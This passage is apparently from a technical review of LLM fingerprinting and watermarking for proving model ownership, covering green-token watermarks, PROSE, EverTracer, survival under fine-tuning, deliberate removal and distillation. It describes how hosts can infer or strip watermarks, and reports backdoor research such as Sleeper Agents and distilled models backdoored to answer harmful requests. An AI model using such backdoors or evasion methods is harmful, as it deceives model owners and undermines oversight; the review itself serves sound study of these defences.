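Training used about 82 million tokens and cost about $6 per model. In the same comparison, the hedgehog method used 0.7 million tokens and 1,024 Perinucleus pairs used 7.2 million. Each cost less than a dollar.

### Counting green tokens

To check a suspect model, the owner sends it 1,000 ordinary French questions, collects up to 200 tokens of each answer, and joins the answers into one long text. The owner counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once, since a repeated phrase would add the same evidence again. If L tokens remain and G of them are green, the test statistic is

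$$z = \frac{G - 0.25L}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times L}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Gloaguen and colleagues add a small correction for tokens that follow the same word. They claim a match when an unmarked model would score that high in at most 1 in 1,000 tests, which corresponds to a z of about 3.1.

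Suppose 60 of an answer's 200 tokens are green. About 50 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is 1.6. About one unmarked answer in 20 would score at least that high. If the owner collects 20,000 tokens and 30% are still green, the excess over chance grows from 10 to 1,000, but the standard deviation grows only to 61, so z is 16. With 100,000 tokens, a green share of 25.4% would be enough, giving a z of 2.9.

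This is why the watermark can withstand changes that prevent an exact match. All three models in the study, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, passed even when a system prompt told them to talk like a pirate or to discuss only the weather. When the prompt required English, the models mostly complied, but their answers to French questions still carried the signal, though more weakly. A paraphraser built by other researchers to remove Red-Green watermarks severely weakened the signal in each answer, so the owner needed about 50 answers to detect the watermark. At GPT-5's prices, 1,000 questions would cost about 20 cents.

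The false alarm rate doesn't depend on how an unrelated model writes, because the key assigns the colours at random and any text written without knowledge of the key should be about a quarter green. The unmarked models never passed, but there were too few tests to confirm a rate of one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the owner chose the key beforehand. Someone who tried 1,000 keys on the same answers would expect one to pass by chance, so an honest owner should publish a commitment to the key, as Adi and colleagues proposed for triggers. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest using further evidence, such as training records, computing logs or even electricity bills, against people who mark someone else's model and then claim it.

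### Domains with few ways to continue

The boost changes little when the model is almost certain of the next token. Mathematical answers often allow only one correct number or symbol, so they hold less of the signal than French conversation. Gloaguen and colleagues also watermarked a Qwen model for mathematics and another for medicine. Both passed with 1,000 questions, but the number needed varied between domains.

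Sun and colleagues had more trouble with mathematics. When they trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, only one of three models passed. All three passed with a different mathematical dataset, but the watermarked Llama-3.2-3B failed in 7 of 19 altered settings, including greedy decoding and one of the four kinds of pruning. The researchers trained with LoRA, which often implants a less robust watermark than full fine-tuning, so the domain may not be the only cause.

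The two groups' results also differ on whether the watermark stays in its domain. Gloaguen and colleagues found no signal when they asked a model marked for mathematics about code, medicine or general topics. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a marked Qwen2.5-7B passed the one-in-1,000 threshold on general questions in two altered settings. The unmarked version had already come fairly close, with a score that would occur by chance about once in 70 tests. The key may therefore happen to give high scores to Qwen's usual English wording, which would affect every test with the same key.

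### Worse French

The French watermark changed average accuracy over eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point. Gloaguen and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the models' written answers from 0 to 10, and these grades fell sharply in French.

| Model | French benchmark accuracy | Grade for French answers | Grade for general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% to 45% | 5.10 to 3.18 | 5.78 to 5.52 |
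| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% to 57% | 6.47 to 5.12 | 6.62 to 6.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% to 63% | 6.90 to 4.82 | 6.86 to 6.64 |

In one of their examples, the watermarked Llama-3.2-1B writes "Un little tube PVC" in instructions for fixing a dripping tap. The boost makes such errors likely. If grammar leaves the green tokens a combined probability of only 1%, adding 4 to their scores raises it to 36%. Multiple-choice benchmarks will mostly miss this kind of damage.

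*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 French creative writing prompts. Accuracy on the French benchmark fell from 64% to 61%, but the average grade for the writing, this time from GPT-5, fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27. Gloaguen and colleagues had reported only a minimal rise in perplexity, but Hwang and colleagues found that Gloaguen's code had computed the average entropy of the model's predictions instead. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so it can stay low while the text gets much worse.

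A smaller boost does less harm. Gloaguen and colleagues chose a boost of 4 because they considered detection more important, but they note that owners can lower it and ask more questions. Hwang and colleagues report that a boost of 2 still more than doubles the perplexity, and that a boost of 1 is too weak to detect in the hardest of their altered settings.

### Boosting only the close alternatives

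Hwang and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from using a watermark designed for text to check a model. A text watermark has to be detectable in a single short document, so it needs a strong signal at nearly every token. An owner checking a model can combine 1,000 answers, so the signal in each can be sparse.

Their version therefore boosts a green token only if its score is close to that of the model's first choice. Suppose the model gives the French words "petit" a probability of 0.40 and "court" 0.30, and only "court" is green. The boost makes "court" the likely choice, and the sentence still works. If a red word has a probability of 0.99, no green token is close enough to be boosted, so the word stays the same. To check a suspect model, the owner runs its answers through the original model, finds the positions where the top two choices were nearly tied, and counts green tokens only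 there.

With the boost still at 4, two such settings raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by only 2% and 4%. When Hwang and colleagues boosted randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability, perplexity rose by 11% and 25%, so the improvement doesn't come from sparseness alone. Perinucleus responses, which Nasery also helped develop, limit damage in the same way. At the sparser settings, however, 256 tokens were too few to detect the watermark, so the owner has to collect many more.

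### PROSE and the last sentence of an answer

Sun and colleagues introduced PROSE in September 2026. It changes how the model phrases its conclusions and leaves the choice of individual words alone. It uses abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and relations between them. Sun and colleagues then replace particular verbs, names and numbers with general labels, so that "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" fit the same template. The owner keeps four such templates secret for each domain. The mathematics templates relate a calculation to its result, and the medical templates relate the evidence to a diagnosis.

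To make training data, the owner gives DeepSeek-v4-pro a question and one of the templates and asks for a complete answer whose last sentence matches the template. The answers don't always match, so a program parses the last sentence of each one, scores how well its graph fits the template, and discards the answer if the score is below 0.75. The owner mixes 500 of the remaining answers with 500 ordinary instruction examples, since the watermarked model might otherwise learn to end every answer this way, and fine-tunes it on the mixture with LoRA.

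To check a model, the owner asks it 100 new questions from the domain and extracts the last sentence of each answer. An automatic judge uses the templates and the parser's scores to decide whether the sentence fits. A verdict of "uncertain" counts as no. The three marked models matched on 96 to 100 of the mathematical questions and 94 to 96 of the medical ones.

### Why PROSE needs 22 matches

Anyone might end an answer with "the result comes to 42", so the owner needs an estimate of how often unmarked models match. Sun and colleagues asked three unmarked models 100 mathematical questions each and found no matches. The true rate could still be above zero, so they took the highest rate p₀ at which a model would have at least a 5% chance of producing no matches in 100 answers:

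$$(1-p_0)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p_0 = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

An unmarked model should then match on at most 2.95 of 100 questions on average. To keep false alarms below one in 1,000, they add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which Nasery and colleagues also used:

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.54$$

Rounding up gives 22 matches, which is enough under the paper's derivation, although its main text requires more than 22. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative at such low rates, and an exact binomial calculation with the same p₀ would require only 10 matches.

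That caution is useful because the estimate covers mathematics only. On medical questions, the same three unmarked models matched on 7, 10 and 6 of 100, well above the assumed 2.95%. If the true rate is 10%, an unmarked model reaches 22 matches only about three times in 10,000. But a model that matched on 10 of 100 could have a true rate as high as 16%, and at that rate it would reach 22 matches about 9% of the time. Repeating the derivation with the medical results gives a threshold of about 35. The marked medical models would still pass, since their lowest count in any altered setting was 64.

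A harder problem is that the matches may not be independent. A model that often ends its solutions with a phrase similar to a template could match on most of the questions at once. A secret key averages out such patterns for green tokens, but it can't do so here because the owner chose the templates to sound natural. The three unmarked models came from only two families, too few to rule this problem out.

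PROSE did not measurably harm ordinary performance. Marked versions of Qwen2.5-3B scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the original on average over six benchmarks. The watermark itself is unlikely to have caused this gain, part of which may come from training on worked solutions written by a much stronger model. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so sampling error alone can shift a single score by about five points and hide small losses. Sun and colleagues did not grade writing quality, which the French watermark harmed.

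The templates rarely appeared outside their domain. A model marked for mathematics never matched its template on 500 questions from five other benchmarks. The exception was one model that matched on 8 of 100 general questions when a system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a concise final sentence.

### EverTracer and memorised news

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) adapts membership inference, a technique for testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The owner picks 100 ordinary texts from a news collection and fine-tunes the model on them with LoRA for 10 to 20 epochs. The model doesn't learn to give any special reply. The owner later tests whether a suspect model has memorised those texts.

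A model can assign a high probability to any text full of common phrases, even if it has not memorised the text, so *EverTracer* compares each text with ten altered versions in which another model has replaced 30% of the tokens. If the suspect model has memorised "Babies can be protected if their woman is given intravenous antibiotics", replacing "woman" with "mother" should lower the probability, even though the new sentence makes more sense. The owner measures the average drop in probability.

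Some texts would show a large drop in any model, so the owner trains a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same collection and subtracts its drop from the suspect model's. In one set of LLaMA2 models that had been fine-tuned further, omitting this step cut the success rate from 76–79% to 12–16%.

The owner runs the same test on texts that neither model has seen, and sets the cut-off so that at most 5% of them pass. The success rate is the share of the 100 secret texts that pass, which was 97% to 100% in four freshly marked models. An unmarked model should pass on about five of the 100. *EverTracer* sets no minimum number of passes for accusing a host, but if each text passes independently of the others, requiring at least 14 would keep false alarms below one in 1,000. The owner should pick the secret texts at random from the collection. A model trained on the whole collection would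 then have memorised the secret and comparison texts equally well, so the test would not wrongly flag it.

The main obstacle is that the owner needs the probability of every token in a text of the owner's choosing, which Xu and colleagues call "gray-box" access. The check won't work through an API that returns only generated text, or one that gives probabilities only for the tokens it generates. With ten altered versions per text, the owner has to score 1,100 texts, plus the unseen ones for comparison.

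A host could hardly recognise the queries, since news text has a lower perplexity than ordinary user instructions. But altering the queries can weaken the watermark. When Xu and colleagues deleted 5% of the characters at random, the watermark's success rate fell to 49% in LLaMA2, but only to 95% in LLaMA3.

The effect on ordinary performance depended on the news collection. Falcon's average over 16 tasks fell from 53.5% to 51.5% with AG News and to 53.4% with XSum. Using more texts or fewer epochs made the drop with AG News smaller, and some combinations scored higher than the original model.

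### Marks that anyone can collect

A fixed pair affects a model's behaviour only when someone sends the trigger, whereas a domain watermark gives watermarked answers to every French speaker or every student with a maths problem. An owner could choose a domain that few people use, but a host who found out could then block it and lose few customers. Blocking all French questions would lose the host more customers, but a fault in the French answers would also harm more people. Gloaguen and colleagues leave this choice to the owner and acknowledge that some users may get worse answers.

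Every marked answer also exposes evidence of the watermark. In the French version, a token's colour depends only on the key and the preceding token. Anyone who suspects the domain can collect many French answers, compare them with an unmarked model's, and see which words follow "le" or "dans" unusually often, since those are probably green. With enough such estimates, a host could steer its output back towards red tokens, and an accuser could train the same pattern into an innocent developer's model. PROSE has only four templates per domain, so a host who reads a few hundred maths answers might notice the recurring endings. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker who infers the templates could filter or rewrite them.

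Once people post marked answers online, other developers may train on them without knowing where they came from. Their models could pick up a little of the pattern, which would invalidate the false alarm calculation for green tokens, because it assumes that the suspect's text is unrelated to the key. PROSE can pass into a distilled model in the same way, whereas fixed pairs normally disappear.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried a compromise that leaves ordinary users' text almost free of the watermark. They added a special token to the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-1B and trained the model to produce the watermark only after that token. They could then detect the watermark from a single 200-token continuation more than 95% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 1%. With four such tokens, each tied to its own key, the average detection rate fell to about 50%. However, the owner again depends on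 a fixed trigger that a host can filter.

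## How much survives further fine-tuning

A host who copies a model often trains it on new data before deploying it, for example to teach it medicine or a company's house style. Most watermark developers report that their own trigger-response pairs survive this training well, but other teams testing the same methods often find that few or none do. The dialogue version of the hedgehog watermark kept 75% to 100% of its pairs in its developers' tests, but 0% when another group tried it on two Llama models. Much of the gap comes from differences in how firmly the owner implanted the pairs and how heavily the host trained the model afterwards.

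### How a pair fades

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the new examples more likely, as given by the gradient, which has one number per weight. One training step changes the log-probability of a response by about the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, one for the trigger-response pair and one averaged over the new examples. Kurita and colleagues used the same formula for BERT.

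Suppose a model has two weights and the pair's gradient is (2, 1). If the new data's gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, and the response becomes less likely. If the new data's gradient is (1, −2), the dot product is zero and the step doesn't affect the pair. New examples can weaken the pair without containing the trigger if they change the same weights, such as those that shape the opening of a reply or determine its language.

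Under greedy decoding, the response appears until further fine-tuning makes another token more likely. Its lead is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is than the next most likely token. Three epochs on Alpaca's 52,000 examples in batches of 64 take about 2,400 steps. Suppose each step reduces the lead by 0.001, or 2.4 in total. If the response has a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely token 0.2, the lead starts at ln 3, or 1.1, and reaches zero before training is half done. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, the lead starts at 3.8, and the response is still about four times as likely as the other token when training ends.

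Nasery and colleagues found that the responses a model forgot from their Perinucleus pairs after fine-tuning had been less probable in the marked model than the ones that lasted. Before marking, the two groups had similar probabilities. An owner therefore can't tell in advance which pairs will last, but can measure the responses' probabilities after implanting them and train the less probable ones further.

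A response's probability can be a misleading measure of its remaining lead over other responses. If a response at 0.99 has a single rival at 0.01, its lead in log-probability is 4.6. Losing 2.4 of that lowers the probability only to 0.90, but losing the remaining 2.2 lowers it to 0.50. A watermark can therefore look almost untouched halfway through a host's training and fail by the end.

### Are rare triggers safer?

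If damage comes from overlap with the new data, triggers unlike anything in that data should last longer. Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, express this idea as a mathematical bound. Their method searches an unmodified model for strange prompts that reliably draw a particular response. It isn't a trigger-response watermark, because nothing is implanted, but the argument applies to any rare prompt.

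They score a prompt by the average log-probability that the original model gives its tokens, and call it rare if the score falls below a threshold. Let η be the learning rate, ρ the share of the host's prompts that are also rare, and L the largest size that any gradient can have. After one step on n examples, the log-probability of the response has changed, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than about

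$$\eta L^{2}\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The first term covers the host's rare prompts, which might strongly affect the trigger-response pair but seldom occur. The second covers examples of ordinary text. Tsai and colleagues assume that the effects of these examples on the pair nearly cancel out on average, leaving only chance imbalances within a batch.

The bound is weak. With a batch size of 64 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.34, so even if the host's data contains no rare prompts, the bound is still about a third of ηL², the worst case for any prompt. It also covers only a single step, and fine-tuning takes thousands.

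The assumption that the effects of ordinary text cancel out matters more. Over 2,400 steps, random changes of 0.01 in either direction typically add up to about 0.5, because most offset each other. A steady loss of 0.001 per step, a tenth the size, adds up to 2.4. Fine-tuning works because its examples move the weights in similar directions, so a small steady change seems quite likely. For instance, thousands of English replies could make a Japanese word less likely after almost any prompt.

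Experiments support part of the theory. When Nasery and colleagues paired triggers with random responses, triggers made of random tokens outlasted English ones. But English triggers with Perinucleus responses outlasted both, so a response that fits the trigger can make up for using a trigger in ordinary English.

The tests for *EverTracer*, the method based on memorised news, provide a harsher check. Xu and colleagues found that none of the hedgehog pairs survived in Llama 3, although the triggers were clearly rare, with a perplexity of 1,048 under that model compared with 48 for Alpaca's instructions. They also tested ProFlingo, which, like *RAFP*, searches an unmodified model for prompts that identify it. Its prompts had perplexities above 11,000, and 65% to 100% of them still worked after the same fine-tuning of Llama 2 and Mistral.

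Rarity may protect behaviour the model already had better than behaviour an owner has just added. Selection may also contribute. Tsai and colleagues optimise each prompt across several fine-tuned versions of the model and several system prompts, and accept it only after repeated successful searches. They report robustness of about 100% for their prompts and about 50% for the hedgehog method. Some of that difference must come from discarding candidates that would have failed.

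### Tests by other teams

Three groups have tested how well the hedgehog method and others survive further fine-tuning. The table gives their results for fixed pairs, excluding each group's own method. A dash means not tested or not specified.

| Tested by | Model | New data | Host's training | Epochs | Hedgehog | Chain & Hash | Perinucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly | LoRA | 1, 2 or 2 | 0% | 0% | – |
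| Xu and colleagues | Falcon 7B | Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly | LoRA | 1, 2 or 2 | 50%, 25%, 50% | 0% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly | LoRA | 1, 2 or 2 | 100%, 75%, 100% | 0% | – |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | LoRA; full | 3 | 0; 1 of 5 checks | – | 0 of 5 checks |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | LoRA; full | 2 | 3; 5 of 5 checks | – | 0 of 5 checks |
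| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | LoRA; full | – | 2; 1 of 5 checks | – | 0 of 5 checks |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | French chats | LoRA; full | 1 | 2; 2 of 5 checks | – | 0 of 5 checks |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B | French chats | LoRA; full | 1 | 0 of 5 checks | – | 0 of 5 checks |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Alpaca | – | 3 | 0 of 8 pairs | 1 of 10 pairs | 0 of 1,024 pairs |
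| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | – | 2 | 1 of 8 pairs | 1 of 10 pairs | 0 of 1,024 pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | – | – | 2 of 8 pairs | 3 of 10 pairs | 0 of 1,024 pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | French chats | – | 1 | 1 of 8 pairs | 6 of 10 pairs | 0 of 1,024 pairs |

The two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues report the share of trigger-response pairs that still work, while Gloaguen and colleagues ran the whole ownership check five times on each model and report how often it succeeded. Their hedgehog check succeeds if any one of eight triggers produces the response, so success in two checks out of five corresponds to each trigger working only about 6% of the time. With only five checks, a gap of one or two successes is weak evidence of a real difference.

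Fixed pairs did badly overall, but the results varied widely between models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, every hedgehog pair still worked in Mistral and none worked in Llama 2, although the recipe and the new data were the same. An owner therefore learns little about how well pairs persist in one model by testing another.

*CTCC*, another fixed design that Sun and colleagues tested, survived further fine-tuning. Its trigger is a contradiction between two messages, and all 95 test conversations still produced the response after fine-tuning on each of the four datasets. The developers' own worst result was lower, at 41% for Llama 2. The owner trains *CTCC* on hundreds of different conversations that all lead to one response, which may link trigger and response more strongly than ten isolated pairs do.

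### Marks spread over many answers

Each group's own method did much better than the fixed pairs in the table. The French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues passed all five checks on all three models after every kind of fine-tuning, including training on French conversations, which overlap with the watermark as directly as a host's data could. The training weakened the signal in each answer, but 1,000 answers were enough to recover it. A fixed response has no such margin, because it disappears from greedy output once another token becomes more likely.

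Collecting many answers doesn't guarantee success, though. Sun and colleagues used LoRA to train a mathematical version of this watermark into Qwen2.5-3B, and it passed after further fine-tuning on only one of four datasets. The chance of an unmarked model scoring as high was 0.001 after Dolly (just low enough to pass), 0.002 after French chats, 0.025 after Alpaca and 0.34 after mathematical training. The mathematical dataset, which matched the watermark's own domain, did the most damage. The signal may have been weaker from the start because they tested the model with school word problems but had trained the watermark on a different mathematical collection. Their own method, PROSE, passed after all four datasets.

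The results in *EverTracer* varied more. When the owner had used texts from the XSum news collection, the share that still passed was between 82% and 98% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and new data, but only 15% for Mistral after fine-tuning on Alpaca. When the owner had used AG News, the share ranged from 18% to 90%. Even the 15% result is above a threshold of 14 passes out of 100, which would keep false alarms below one in 1,000.

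### How much data, and what kind

Training on more data erases more pairs, but each extra example matters less than the one before. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a model containing Perinucleus pairs on different amounts of Alpaca data and found that persistence fell almost logarithmically, so each doubling of the data erases roughly the same number of pairs. Going from 25,000 examples to 50,000 erases about as many pairs as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

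This slowdown makes sense if the gradients shrink as the model learns the new data. Once the model answers Alpaca's questions well, the remaining examples produce smaller gradients, so their dot products with the trigger-response pair's gradient shrink too. Learning rates also usually fall during training, which would add to the slowdown.

The pattern is only partly reassuring for owners. A company might fine-tune on millions of examples, and 3.3 million is six doublings of Alpaca's 52,000. If each doubling reduced survival by five percentage points, a watermark that kept 77% of its pairs after Alpaca would keep 47%. That would still be ample for an owner with 1,024 pairs but might not be enough for one with ten. This extrapolation needs testing before anyone relies on it, because new kinds of data can do more damage than repeated exposure to the same kind.

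The type of data also mattered in the same experiments. Fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a collection of mathematical problems, erased fewer trigger-response pairs than fine-tuning on Alpaca, even though MathInstruct has about four times as many examples. It also erased fewer when the researchers cut MathInstruct to 50,000 examples. They suggest that training on MathInstruct interferes less because its prompts are less similar to the triggers, which are ordinary English sentences.

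The results for Chain & Hash in the table follow the same pattern. Its triggers were natural questions, and only one of ten still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, which consist mainly of general English questions. Three still worked after fine-tuning on mathematics, and six after French conversations. These results match what the gradient formula predicts, but ten pairs in one model are too few to confirm it.

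An owner who expects the model to be put to a particular use could choose triggers far from that use. If the model is likely to become a medical assistant, questions about medieval shipbuilding should survive fine-tuning better as triggers than questions about symptoms. However, most hosts also use general instruction data, which overlaps a little with every topic.

When datasets differ in other ways, the number of examples can be a poor guide to how much of a watermark survives. Xu and colleagues used 6,000 ShareGPT conversations and 52,000 Alpaca examples, yet fine-tuning on ShareGPT erased more hedgehog pairs in both Falcon and Mistral. They trained for two passes over ShareGPT and one over Alpaca, and a conversation usually contains far more text than an Alpaca answer. The hedgehog trigger is also written as a conversation, which may have increased its overlap with ShareGPT.

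### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning. Many developers then use preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it has written itself. Gloaguen and colleagues mention such techniques but test only supervised training, the most common kind.

The gradient formula still applies, with a different loss for the new data. These methods often penalize drift from the model's starting point, which here is the marked model. The penalty might therefore help preserve the watermark, although it usually applies only to the prompts used in training. The rewards could also weaken the watermark, because answering a question with "hedgehog" would score badly if anything like a trigger appeared during training.

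The closest evidence comes from research on attacks. Nasery and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which backdoors survived safety training that included reinforcement learning. They note that the study implanted only two backdoors. Each had to work across many different prompts, which takes much more training than a fixed trigger-response pair, so the result does not show that ten or a thousand such pairs would last as well.

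### Why the published figures disagree

How an owner implants the pairs explains part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used LoRA for every method to make the comparison equal, so the 0% for the Llama models is for the LoRA version of the hedgehog method, which its developers had already found easier to erase.

Their own explanation is less convincing. They compare their results with a figure of about 40% from the original paper, which they treat as the closest match to their setup. But that figure is for the simple template, and they used the dialogue template, which did much better in the original tests. LoRA is a better explanation for the gap, although it can't fully explain it, since Mistral kept nearly all its pairs with the same recipe.

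Chain & Hash also seems to have been weakly implanted to begin with. Its developers train until every response has a probability of at least 0.9, but in the version that Sun and colleagues implanted in Qwen2.5-3B, only seven of the ten pairs worked before any further fine-tuning, and only three worked at a sampling temperature of 1. Sun and colleagues had rebuilt the list of responses and the varied system prompts because the official release did not include them. Pairs implanted this weakly would be expected to fade quickly.

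The host's learning rate matters too, because the damage from each step is proportional to it. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca for two epochs at a rate of 0.00001, while Gloaguen and colleagues used three epochs at 0.00002. If the batches were the same size, Gloaguen's fine-tuning moved the weights about three times as far in total. Sun and colleagues used the same host settings as Gloaguen, but implanted most of the watermarks, including their own, at five times the host's rate. Their results might be worse if the host also trained at that higher rate.

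Prompt format can have a similar effect. Gloaguen and colleagues put the hedgehog triggers into each model's standard chat format because they consider it the most realistic setting. A host who fine-tunes a chat model will probably use that format too, in which case every new example shares some tokens with the trigger. The original version placed the trigger after a description of a helpful assistant, which a host's data may not contain.

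#### What counts as a match

Studies disagree most about Perinucleus pairs. Nasery and colleagues found that 77% of 1,024 pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. The other two groups also implanted 1,024 pairs but found that almost none survived, except in one small Llama model that still passed after full fine-tuning on mathematics.

The studies counted matches differently. Nasery and colleagues used one-token responses and counted a pair if that token was still the most likely. The other groups had the model write a longer reply, with one unusual token near the beginning, and required the whole reply to match exactly. One example from Gloaguen and colleagues has more than 70 words. A model that reproduces each token with 98% probability will get a 50-token reply exactly right only 36% of the time. Their test requires 401 matches out of 1,024, or 39%, so this model would fail despite reproducing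 nearly every token.

The number of matches required can also reverse a result. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the hedgehog watermark needed one match out of eight to pass, and Chain & Hash needed two out of ten. The hedgehog watermark passed after fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, and Chain & Hash passed after two. Chain & Hash would have passed after all four if it had needed only one match, and the hedgehog watermark would have passed after only one dataset if it had needed two.

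These rules don't protect equally well against false accusations. If an unrelated model has a 0.001 chance of matching each trigger, the binomial formula shows that it would pass the hedgehog rule almost 180 times as often as the Chain & Hash rule. In a table that shows only "detected" or "not detected", the hedgehog method therefore looks sturdier than Chain & Hash partly because its rule requires much less evidence. Publishing the number of matches avoids this problem, and Sun and colleagues do so in their appendix for the methods they compared with their own.

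#### Testing a rival's method

In all three comparisons, the researchers' own watermark came out at or near the top. This can happen without bad faith, because a team spends months tuning its own method and then runs the others with default or matched settings. Sun and colleagues went further for the green-token watermark, switching to the original training data when their first attempt failed, but it still did much worse than in its developers' tests.

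A fairer test would let each developer implant a watermark in the same model, with their own choice of method and settings but the same limit on lost performance. Someone with no method of their own would then fine-tune every copy in the same way and publish the match counts. Until then, a developer's figure is best read as what the method can achieve when implanted carefully, and a rival's figure as what it achieves when implanted by someone with less practice. Owners who follow a published recipe may well get results closer to the rival's figure.

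### Deliberate removal

A host who sets out to remove a watermark can do far more damage to it than one who fine-tunes the model for other reasons. In published tests, short fine-tuning aimed at the watermark cut the success rate of three methods from 100% to 0%. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, dishonest hosts could evade most of ten schemes while keeping the model useful.

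*iSeal* (AAAI 2026) is designed to withstand hosts of this kind. Its developers assume that the host controls everything between the owner's question and the answer, may have learned some of the pairs from other people, and may rewrite the model's output. They therefore put part of the watermark in a private encoder outside the model, which the owner keeps. The owner also scores how closely an answer resembles the expected one, rather than requiring an exact match, and uses error correction to compensate for altered parts. The developers report a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks.

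The defence depends on keeping the encoder and its key secret, which becomes harder if the owner has to prove a claim to a court or an outside expert. The host must also keep answering the owner's queries with enough of the model's real output to compare. The encoder does not help if the host recognises the queries and refuses to answer them.

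## What a distilled model inherits

A distilled student does not inherit the teacher's watermarked weights, so it can acquire the watermark only from the teacher's answers to the host's questions. If none of those questions contains a trigger, the student is never trained on the trigger's paired response.

### Why a secret trigger gets lost

If the trigger is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 128,000¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10⁵¹, possible triggers. A host who sends a million random ten-token prompts has a chance of about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of including the right one. Even with 1,000-token prompts, each of which has 991 places where the trigger could start, the chance is only about 8 × 10⁻⁴³.

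Because real prompts are not random, they are even less likely than random text to contain a garbled trigger, but more likely to contain one in ordinary English, especially if the owner has implanted thousands of triggers. One or two accidental matches should still have little effect, because a student needs repeated examples. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled models that refused any request containing the rare string "tq". When 60 of a Qwen student's 3,000 training prompts ended in "tq", the student reacted to it no differently than to similar strings. The student learned the difference when 150 prompts did.

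When the owner tries to make the watermark harmless, a distilled model also becomes less likely to inherit it. A marked model should answer ordinary questions as it did before, and the more closely its answers match the original ones, the less evidence of the watermark they contain.

### Training on text or on probabilities

A host who distils through an API usually gets only text, and trains the student to make each of the teacher's tokens more probable. A host who has the teacher's weights, for example to make a smaller version of an open model, can also compute the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The student then learns to match the whole distribution by minimising the KL divergence between its own probabilities and the teacher's.

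Training a student model on the teacher's probabilities could in principle pass on traces that the teacher's text would hide. Suppose that implanting the response "hedgehog" raised that word's probability in ordinary sentences from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word would still hardly ever appear in the teacher's answers, but its probability would be higher at every position.

In practice, training a student on its teacher's full probabilities has not been enough to pass on a trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 models, each with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests, into clean Llama 2 models. They used full probabilities and the prompts from Alpaca. The triggers worked in 10% to 93% of attempts on the teachers but in less than 6% on the students. Even without a trigger, the students answered 1% to 4% of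 harmful requests. The most reliable backdoor fell from 93% to 2%. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the trigger words being rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions. They also found that triggers combining words common in the host's data can pass to a student.

Sumit and colleagues got the same result in three model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, using a loss that weighted text and probabilities equally. When no training prompt contained "tq", the students' refusal rate for that string was within 0.4 percentage points of their average for six similar strings.

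The kind of training did matter once 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Qwen students trained on both text and probabilities refused 95% of the time, and those trained on text alone refused 62% of the time. A third group, trained on human-written answers with the same refusal added to the 150 triggered prompts, refused only about 10% of the time. The text-only group and the human-answer group saw the same refusals, so the gap must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit another model's writing more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few triggered examples.

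Even without a teacher, the Llama and Gemma students learned the refusal from the 150 examples and gave it for 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. An owner's main obstacle is therefore getting the trigger into the host's prompts, which the owner doesn't control.

### Students that start from the same weights

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which seemed to offer a way around this. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

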